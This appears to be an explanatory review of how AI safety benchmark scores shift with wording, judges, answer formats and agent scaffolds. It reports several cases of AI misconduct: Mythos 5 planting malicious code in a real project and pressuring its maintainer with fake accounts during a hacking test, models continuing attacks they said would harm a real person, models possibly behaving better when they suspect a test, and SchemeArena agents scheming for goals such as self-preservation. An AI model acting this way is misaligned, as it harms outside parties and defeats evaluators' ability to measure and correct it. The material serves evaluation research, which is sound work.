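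Del Giudice and Gangestad would probably not call this instability. Deferring to a stated view and losing confidence when challenged seem to be different tendencies. If so, the two kinds of message measure different things. Rewording a message within one kind is a fairer test, and the rankings mostly held when this was done. The separation between opinions and disputes also reappeared with paraphrased messages and 80 new stories, though it was somewhat weaker. Adding insults to a dispute reduced its effect but left the ranking of models much the same.

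The sycophancy score also depends on the mix of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 25 points on average under the fairly confident opinion, but by 92 points on the ten stories where its own answers were most divided. A benchmark with more borderline stories would therefore make the model look much more sycophantic.

Even a stable rate of changed answers doesn't show whether the changes are bad. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have one correct answer. Under the same opinion message, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more readily than correct ones, often after redoing the calculation, while Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. If every changed answer is counted as sycophancy, both models appear sycophantic, although Sonnet was mostly correcting its own mistakes.

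### A stable direction and an unstable size

Some conclusions hold across many changes of wording. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh applied specification curves to language models that simulate survey respondents, which some social scientists use in place of interviews. They varied the model, persona, question framing, system prompt, temperature and number of examples, and ran 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 US election survey. The simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third.

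Which choice mattered most depended on the topic. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variance and the choice of model 6.5%. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. The simulation also exaggerated the gap between the parties, which on the well-posed questions was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as among real respondents. A researcher could therefore rely on the simulation to learn which party favours a policy, but not to measure how divided the country is.

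Text that users don't write, such as the system message, can affect the result of a safety test as much as the request does. Beyer and colleagues ran an automated attack that searches for character strings that stop a model from refusing. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's recommended template and on 47% without the system message. Among the reasonable set-ups that kept a system message, success ranged from 71% to 85%.

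### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scorer

A scoring program that accepts only one answer format can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. If a model answers "B" to one prompt and "the second option" to another, a program that searches for a capital letter will mark the second answer wrong, although the model's choice hasn't changed. The institutes' maths exercise included a fault of this kind. In principle, such faults could account for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts.

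Larsen's data give this argument some support. When partial compliance counts as refusal, the flip rate across all 20 replies falls from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the flips depended on the distinction between refusal and partial compliance. When partial compliance counts as full compliance, the rate falls to 17.8%. But merging two labels can only reduce the number of flips, so some of the drop was inevitable.

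*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on well-known benchmarks under 48 combinations of prompt template, decoding setting, number of examples and scoring method. In 36 of the combinations, the model wrote a free answer and a program extracted a label from it. In the other 12, the software picked the listed option to which the model assigned the highest probability. For each pair of models, the paper reports the share of combinations that reversed the pair's usual ranking. The table gives that share, which cannot exceed 50%, for the least stable pair.

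| Benchmark | All 48 combinations | Written answers only | Option probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48% | 36% | 0% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 44% | 25% | 8% |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| XSTest (refusing harmless requests) | 29% | 36% | 17% |

If rigid parsing caused all the reversals, they should disappear in the last column. They do on TruthfulQA, and only one combination in 12 is reversed on BBQ, but reversals become more common on ToxiGen. The option-probability runs also had no random sampling, so differences may not be due to parsing alone. Reading probabilities is also a different measurement from reading an answer, so it can't show how a more lenient parser would have scored the same text.

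Li and colleagues also dropped every combination in which the program failed to find a label in more than 5% of any model's answers. The figure fell from 29% to 28% on XSTest and rose from 35% to 36% on ToxiGen, so unreadable answers explain little of either result. This check would not catch answers in which the program found the wrong label, and the team lists a manual audit of the program as future work.

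On XSTest, an evaluator could rank the three models in any of the six possible orders by choosing among the 48 combinations of settings. Five orders were still possible with only the more conventional settings. However, these counts include even the narrowest reversals, and with about 295 questions per benchmark, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 3 points. Some of the reversals are probably between nearly tied models that the test can't separate.

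### When the judge changes

Changing the judge can move a safety score much more than asking the model the same question again. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 87.0% of them as refusals and 5.6% as full compliance. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 80.4% as refusals and 8.3% as full compliance, a compliance rate about 1.5 times as high. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.62.

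A judge's strictness affects models' scores, but it can change their ranking only if it varies from model to model. Beyer and colleagues found that it does vary when they compared two widely used judges, one from the HarmBench benchmark and one from StrongREJECT, on over five million replies. The gap between the judges' results varied by up to 24% across models and 25% across attacks. The 24% figure comes from four versions of Mistral 7B, so even closely related models can write in ways that suit one judge better than the other.

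A judge's false positives also inflate the success rates of attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe replies as harmful, and an attack counts as successful if any of 100 replies gets that label. If the errors are independent, the attack will appear to succeed on 63% of requests ($1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63$) against a model that never says anything harmful. An attack with one attempt would appear to succeed on only 1%. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend accounting for the judge's false positives when evaluating such attacks, and checking about 100 replies by hand when testing any new attack or defence.

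They also present the counterarguments that small datasets and imperfect judges can still reveal a large effect, that researchers keep improving the judges, and that other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly with flawed metrics. These arguments seem right for a defence that cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 10%, but they are less reassuring for a claim that one model is five points safer than another.

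Scores vary even between standard software packages. Li and colleagues ran nominally the same tests of Qwen 2.5 7B in three popular packages, and the scores spanned 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. One package compared the probabilities of whole answers, for instance, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The packages also drew their own samples of questions, so the gap has more than one cause. Someone who reads only the benchmark's name and the score would not know that the packages had measured different things.

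### Replaying one incident

Tests of agents often rest on a few long scenarios, because each run is expensive and someone has to build the environment. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could solve a hacking challenge, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project unrelated to the challenge, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

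AISI's *Incident Report* records unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of that challenge, across several models. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5's rate was therefore 21% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 35%), measured on only one challenge.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for AISI. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary, and they took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications that stated or implied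 that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They had the model continue from this point 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, with simulated tools and no internet access.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. With about four or more clarifications, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The finding that it attacks despite evidence that the target is real therefore held at every level of clarification the team tried.

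Instructions did make a difference. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attack rate fell from 100% to 12% (3 of 25 runs), which is still worrying given an explicit prohibition.

The gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The behaviour was the same in both comparisons, so the conclusion that most models knowingly attack depends partly on how the researchers asked.

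The 100% can't be compared with the original 21%. In the original challenge, a run counted if the model chose at some point to act outside its limits. Every replay began with the attack already under way, and the model counted as continuing even if it only prepared a further step. Running the replay hundreds of times gives a precise estimate of how often the model continues from that one moment, but not of how often models reach such a point in other tasks.

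### A hundred other scenarios

To test whether the behaviour was specific to one challenge, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they classified the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
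| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 was the worst model both here and in the replay, so that part of the ranking held despite a large change of scenario. The ranking at the bottom of the table is less reliable. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% and never tried to deliver an attack in these scenarios, but in the replay GPT-5.5 often continued one and Opus 5.5 did not. The reasons in the last column also support different verdicts on the two models, since a model that stops because it can't create an email account may not stop when it can.

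Some scores also depend on the set-up. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on text length before the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low. Opus 5, one of the models under test, also ran the simulated environments and classified the transcripts. Given how much judges can disagree, a second grader would be a useful check on the smaller differences.

### When the model suspects a test

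Safety scores also vary with a model's beliefs about its situation, which evaluators can't set directly. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no harm, which would make it look more dangerous than it is in real use. If it believes someone is testing its alignment, it may hold back, which would make it look safer.

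GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. The team therefore left it out of the main replay analysis, and its 32% figure is hard to interpret. But even in a simulation, the attacks went beyond its instructions. Models can also be wrong about whether a situation is real, as Mythos 5 was in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation isn't real.

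The most encouraging result in the table has the opposite problem. Scores clearly fell, from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for the Anthropic models released after it, but those later models also suspected an alignment test much more often. The drop therefore doesn't show that training made the models safer, since they may have behaved better because they suspected a test. AISI's team says it cannot confidently separate the two explanations. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

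Comparing only the runs in which a model mentions no suspicion of a test may not remove the effect of suspicion. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one in 45% of its answers. Either the question prompted the idea, or the model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If it can, the runs with no stated suspicion would still include some in which the model had adjusted its behaviour.

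## How answer format and scaffolding change safety scores

Most safety benchmarks send a question straight to a model and score the reply. Many products instead run the model inside a scaffold, software that splits tasks, adds prompts or passes outputs between calls. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scores from direct questioning hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. He preregistered the main study and published it in March, but his October revision replaced several of the headline results.

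### Four ways to put the same question

The study tested six models on 2,617 items from four benchmarks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench combined). The first three are multiple choice.

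Each model answered every item in four set-ups. One was a direct call. In the ReAct set-up, the model could alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model checked the first copy's draft for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the first copy could then revise it. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answered them, and a final call (the "reducer") combined the answers.

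This gave 62,808 replies, of which Gringras analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded replies were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro.

| Set-up | Safe answers | Change from direct call | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
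| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The 7.3-point fall is an average over very different results. Under map-reduce, TruthfulQA scores fell from 83.5% to 64.2% and BBQ scores fell by about 8 points. Sycophancy scores hardly changed, and scores on the refusal benchmark rose. That rise may not reflect better safety, because 375 of the benchmark's 500 requests are harmless, so a model that complies more often with all requests gains points. In the March version, map-reduce cut Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests from 88% to 62%.

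### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test can't show that two set-ups are equally safe, since a small or noisy study will also fail to find a difference. An equivalence test puts the burden the other way round. The analyst fixes a margin $\Delta$ in advance, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses about the true difference $\delta$:

$$\delta \le -\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta \ge \Delta.$$

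Rejecting both at the 5% level amounts to finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

ReAct (−1.19 to −0.30) and multi-agent (−1.37 to −0.28) both count as equivalent to a direct call within a margin of 2 points, the smallest difference Gringras had decided would matter. Both also differ significantly from a direct call, because the study was large enough to detect differences smaller than that margin.

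The equivalence holds on average, but only four of the 12 pairings of a scaffold with a benchmark passed the test. The multi-agent set-up lowered the overall scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. Each item in BBQ describes two people and asks, for example, which of them stole something. When the passage doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and the multi-agent set-up raised the share of these answers from 96.8% to 98.6%. But when the passage does say, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic's instructions to look for bias seem to have led the model to drop answers that the passage supported.

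A follow-up on 300 BBQ items also supports this. Passing the answer through a chain of neutral review steps changed accuracy by less than 4 points in all six models. Strongly worded instructions to reconsider the answer for bias lowered accuracy in every model, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). The March version presented the follow-up as a confirmatory test on new items, but the October version calls it descriptive because all the items also appear in the main study and Gringras did not run the tests he had registered.

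### Tracing the lost answer options

To find out why map-reduce did so much worse, Gringras logged the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs. The reducer received the original question, so it had to choose between options using answers from workers that mostly hadn't received those options.

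He then gave the options back to every worker and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items on five models.

| Model | Safe of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

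Across the models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and a new prompt that included the answer options recovered 103 of them (60%). Estimates for individual models are imprecise (the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%). The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so including the options may not explain the whole recovery.

Longer reasoning does not explain the loss. On another set of 200 items, asking a model to reason at length in a single call changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points.

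Gringras goes further in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the essay that presented the March results, writing, "The scaffold finding was actually a format finding." The essay cites a separate experiment in which scaffolding made almost no difference when the answer format was held constant. With multiple choice, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct both with and without the scaffold. With open questions, the counts were 837 with the scaffold and 843 without it.

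But the scaffold in that experiment gave three workers the whole question, including any options, and a fourth call combined their answers. The experiment therefore shows that asking three times and merging the answers does little harm, but it doesn't test breaking a question into pieces. The October version makes this correction and adds that the study cannot determine how much of the map-reduce loss comes from format and how much from reasoning.

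The format explanation also doesn't fit the direction of the change. Models score higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA when the questions are open, so if map-reduce had only turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, scores should have gone up. Instead, DeepSeek picked the biased option in 28.9% of its BBQ answers, up from 2.7%. More likely, workers answer fragments of a question without knowing what the choice is, and the reducer then has to fit their answers to the options. Restoring the options would help under either explanation.

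### Multiple choice against open questions

The same experiment compared the two formats by having five models answer 220 items both ways. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, and a judge model graded the open-ended ones.

| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
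| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The March version reported a multiple-choice score of 83.0% and an open score of 99.2% on BBQ, a gap of 16.2 points, which is more than three times the revised gap. Only the multiple-choice score changed in the revision.

The two controls are weak evidence against the possibility that the judge was lenient. The essay argues that a lenient judge would have raised both, but one stayed flat and the other fell. However, the flat control has only ten items, and its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points. The judge also had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient about bias and strict about facts. Recognising a right answer is easier than recalling it, which could explain the MMLU result. Some of the questions also make little sense without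 their options, and leaving out three that still referred to the missing options cut the gap on direct calls from 8.8 points to 6.0.

Gringras now describes the gaps as differences between whole procedures, including the scoring, and does not claim that they show a change in the models' underlying safety. The two formats arguably test different things, but a claim such as "this model resists sycophancy" covers both. On the sycophancy benchmark, the format changed which model scored highest. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, while Opus led on open questions with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%. Llama 4 came last in both formats.

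### One scaffold, opposite effects

In each of the main study's 500 sycophancy items, a user describes themselves, often including their political views, and asks the model to pick an answer. An answer counts as sycophantic if it is the one the user would favour. On direct calls, 33.8% of answers were not sycophantic. Map-reduce changed this share by 0.4 points on average, which was not significant.

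Two large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the average. Opus fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between the two models shrank from 38 points to 2.4.

An exploratory analysis in the March version suggests why. When the model split the question, the user's politics or values ended up in the sub-questions on half the items for Opus and a quarter for Llama 4. On those items, only 18.7% of Opus's answers and 12.4% of Llama 4's went against the user, compared with 46.0% and 35.8% on the rest. So map-reduce may help a model when it removes the user's opinions and harm it when it repeats them. But the evidence is only a correlation, and it relies on matching text patterns. Questions closely tied to politics could easily produce both more leaks and more agreement with the user.

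The score is also hard to interpret. With two options, a model that picked at random would score about 50%, so part of Llama 4's improvement could be due to its answers becoming more random. More random answers can't explain Opus's fall, which moved its score further from 50%. Unlike Huang and Zhang's test, this one has no control conversation without the user's opinion, so a model counts as sycophantic even if it would have given the same answer anyway.

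### Whether safety rankings reverse

The essay also reports that safety rankings "reverse completely" from one benchmark to another, and that any overall safety score would have a reliability of zero. The basis for this is the generalizability coefficient, which estimates how far differences in models' average scores reflect lasting differences between the models. Leaving out the terms for scaffolds, it is

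$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mb}/n_b},$$

where $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance in the models' general level of safety, $\sigma^2_{mb}$ is the variance in how far each model departs from its own level on particular benchmarks, and $n_b$ is the number of benchmarks. If the second variance is 12 times the first, four benchmarks give $G = 1/(1+3) = 0.25$, and 12 benchmarks give 0.5.

The March estimate was 0.000, with a 95% interval reaching 0.752. The October estimate is 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Six models and four benchmarks are evidently too few to distinguish a useless overall score from a very good one.

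Unrelated rankings would also produce a true coefficient of zero, so even that value would not mean that rankings reverse. Four rankings can't all be reversals of one another, because two that each reverse a third must be identical.

In the format experiment, the order from safest to least safe on multiple-choice BBQ was DeepSeek, Opus, Mistral, Llama 4, GPT-5.2. On sycophancy it was GPT-5.2, Opus, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama 4. GPT-5.2 moved from last to first, but the other four kept the same order except that DeepSeek and Opus swapped. The BBQ order is itself uncertain, because only three answers out of 120 separate the first model from the fourth.

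The March version's own example was Gemini, which came second on BBQ and last on sycophancy. But those were the sycophancy answers that came from the wrong model. The October version drops both the answers and the claim of complete reversal. It concludes that so uncertain a coefficient gives no support for deciding whether to release a model on a single overall score, which seems right. (Gemini now has the highest overall score on direct calls, 89.6%, but only because its average leaves out the benchmark where the other models do worst.)

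Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. Even with that small share, one of the four set-ups can lower the average safety score by 7 points. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variance lies between individual answers. The four set-ups' averages range from 75.9% down to 68.6%, and their variance is about 0.0009, which is about half a per cent of the total of about 0.19.

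### What the 384 specifications varied

Before collecting data, Gringras listed 29 choices that another analyst might make differently, such as which judge to use, how to count partial compliance and how many pieces to create in map-reduce. Combining every option would give about 5.4 billion specifications. He planned to run 1,000 to 2,000 of them, but ran 18 in his main curve and 384 in an exploratory one. The main curve varies which benchmarks and models to include and how to treat unreadable answers. The exploratory curve varies nine choices across five models.

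The map-reduce result was significant in all 18 and, in the March analysis, in 92.6% of the 384. The median odds ratio for the larger set was 0.72, meaning that the odds of a safe answer were 28% lower than on a direct call. He concluded that the finding is robust, which is true at least for this mix of benchmarks. On the refusal benchmark alone, map-reduce raised scores, so a curve that included that benchmark by itself would have shown mixed results.

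The multi-agent result is less settled because its direction depends on the analysis. The main analysis found that this set-up made models significantly less safe, by 0.8 points, but in 74.2% of the 384 specifications it made them significantly safer.

Switching the scoring method from a judge model to keyword detection also changed four of five exploratory findings. Map-reduce appeared to raise needless refusals by 32.1 points when scored by keywords, but by only 1.2 points when scored by the judge. The keyword program had misclassified long explanations of a refusal as partial compliance.

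Gringras built most of the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test and scored highest among the five with results on all four benchmarks. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points and the other two scaffolds' effects are no longer significant. But leaving Opus out can't show whether the prompts and answer extraction suit it, so he asks for a replication by a team that uses a different model. A configuration error also capped every reply at 1,024 tokens, although he had registered 2,048 for the scaffolds. In a side test of ready-made agent software, he found by reading the replies that the answer-extraction program had counted the pronoun "I" as the letter of a chosen option, which produced most of a 48-point gap between two packages.

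The scaffolds were simple ones without outside tools such as web search, and the study did not test deception or dangerous abilities.

### Changing one condition at a time

Each of these scaffolds changed several things together, including the number of calls, the prompts and the information each call received. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, designed a benchmark to separate such conditions for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the agent's users want. Each of its 400 scenarios gives an agent a job, tools, a set of files and a harmless task that it can finish without scheming. The researchers then vary four factors:

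- whether the agent also has a long-term goal, such as preserving itself;
- whether it is under pressure, for example from a warning that failure will lead to its replacement;
- how much the instructions hint at ways to pursue the goal (not at all, lightly or in detail);
- whether someone monitors nothing, only its actions, or its actions and its reasoning.

Across five agents, an explicit long-term goal increased scheming more than any other factor tested, although agents sometimes schemed with none of the factors present. Hints mainly helped agents turn plans into action. The Qwen models schemed in nearly every scenario after light hints, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similar rates. Pressure often led agents to reason about scheming without doing it. Monitoring only the agents' actions increased scheming in several closed models, so testing only under that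 condition would not have shown how they behave unobserved.

The rates themselves are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it. Comparing conditions within the same scenarios avoids much of this problem, but the selection may still exaggerate the effects of a long-term goal and a light hint. The models had both during the selection, which favours scenarios where those two factors lead to scheming.
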